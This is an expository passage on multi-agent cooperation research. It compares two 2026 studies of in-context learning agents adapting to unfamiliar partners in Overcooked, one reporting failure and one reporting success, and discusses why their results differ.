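Most of these experiments give an agent very little time to learn about its partner. Zhang and Liang's participants played one short game with each agent, and agents in Hanabi start each game with no memory of the last. Like the ten-round door game, such tests favour agents with prior knowledge. Over a longer series of games, an agent might discover a partner's habits for itself.

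Two studies from 2026 tried this with *in-context* learners, which are networks that receive a record of recent play as part of their input and adapt to it without further training. The studies reached opposite results.

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on about 150 million steps of *Overcooked V2* with 80 different partners. They then paired the networks with hand-written programs that behaved differently from the training partners. Scores didn't improve across 100 short games with the same partner. In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and a random baseline averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, the methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, and the baseline averaged 8.0. Larger networks, longer records and information about the partner's actions gave no reliable improvement.

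Those averages are weak evidence of how well a better learner could do, because the partner often determined the result. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most self-sufficient partner earned about 40 points whichever agent it played with, including the random one. The least capable partner earned about zero. The clearest failure was in Test-time Wide, where the random baseline broke even but both methods' trained networks made mistakes that lost points on average.

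*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an in-context learner adapted to unfamiliar partners within a handful of games. Its training data came from pairs of agents in which one had a hidden preference, such as a liking for certain kitchen tasks, and the other had learned the best response to it. The learner was trained to predict the best-response action from a record of the pair's earlier games. With a new partner, it started with an empty record and filled it in as they played. In the original Overcooked, it outperformed methods that train with a varied population and methods that retrain the agent for each new partner. People also preferred it as a partner.

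Wang and colleagues' network builds on one of the two methods that failed for Jing and colleagues, so the type of network is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Wang and colleagues tested their network with partners who had the same kind of hidden preferences as the training partners, while Jing and colleagues chose partners deliberately unlike any in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jing and colleagues' networks also failed with new partners of the kind they had trained with. The original Overcooked also lets each cook see the whole kitchen, which makes a partner's habits easier to observe than in *Overcooked V2*.
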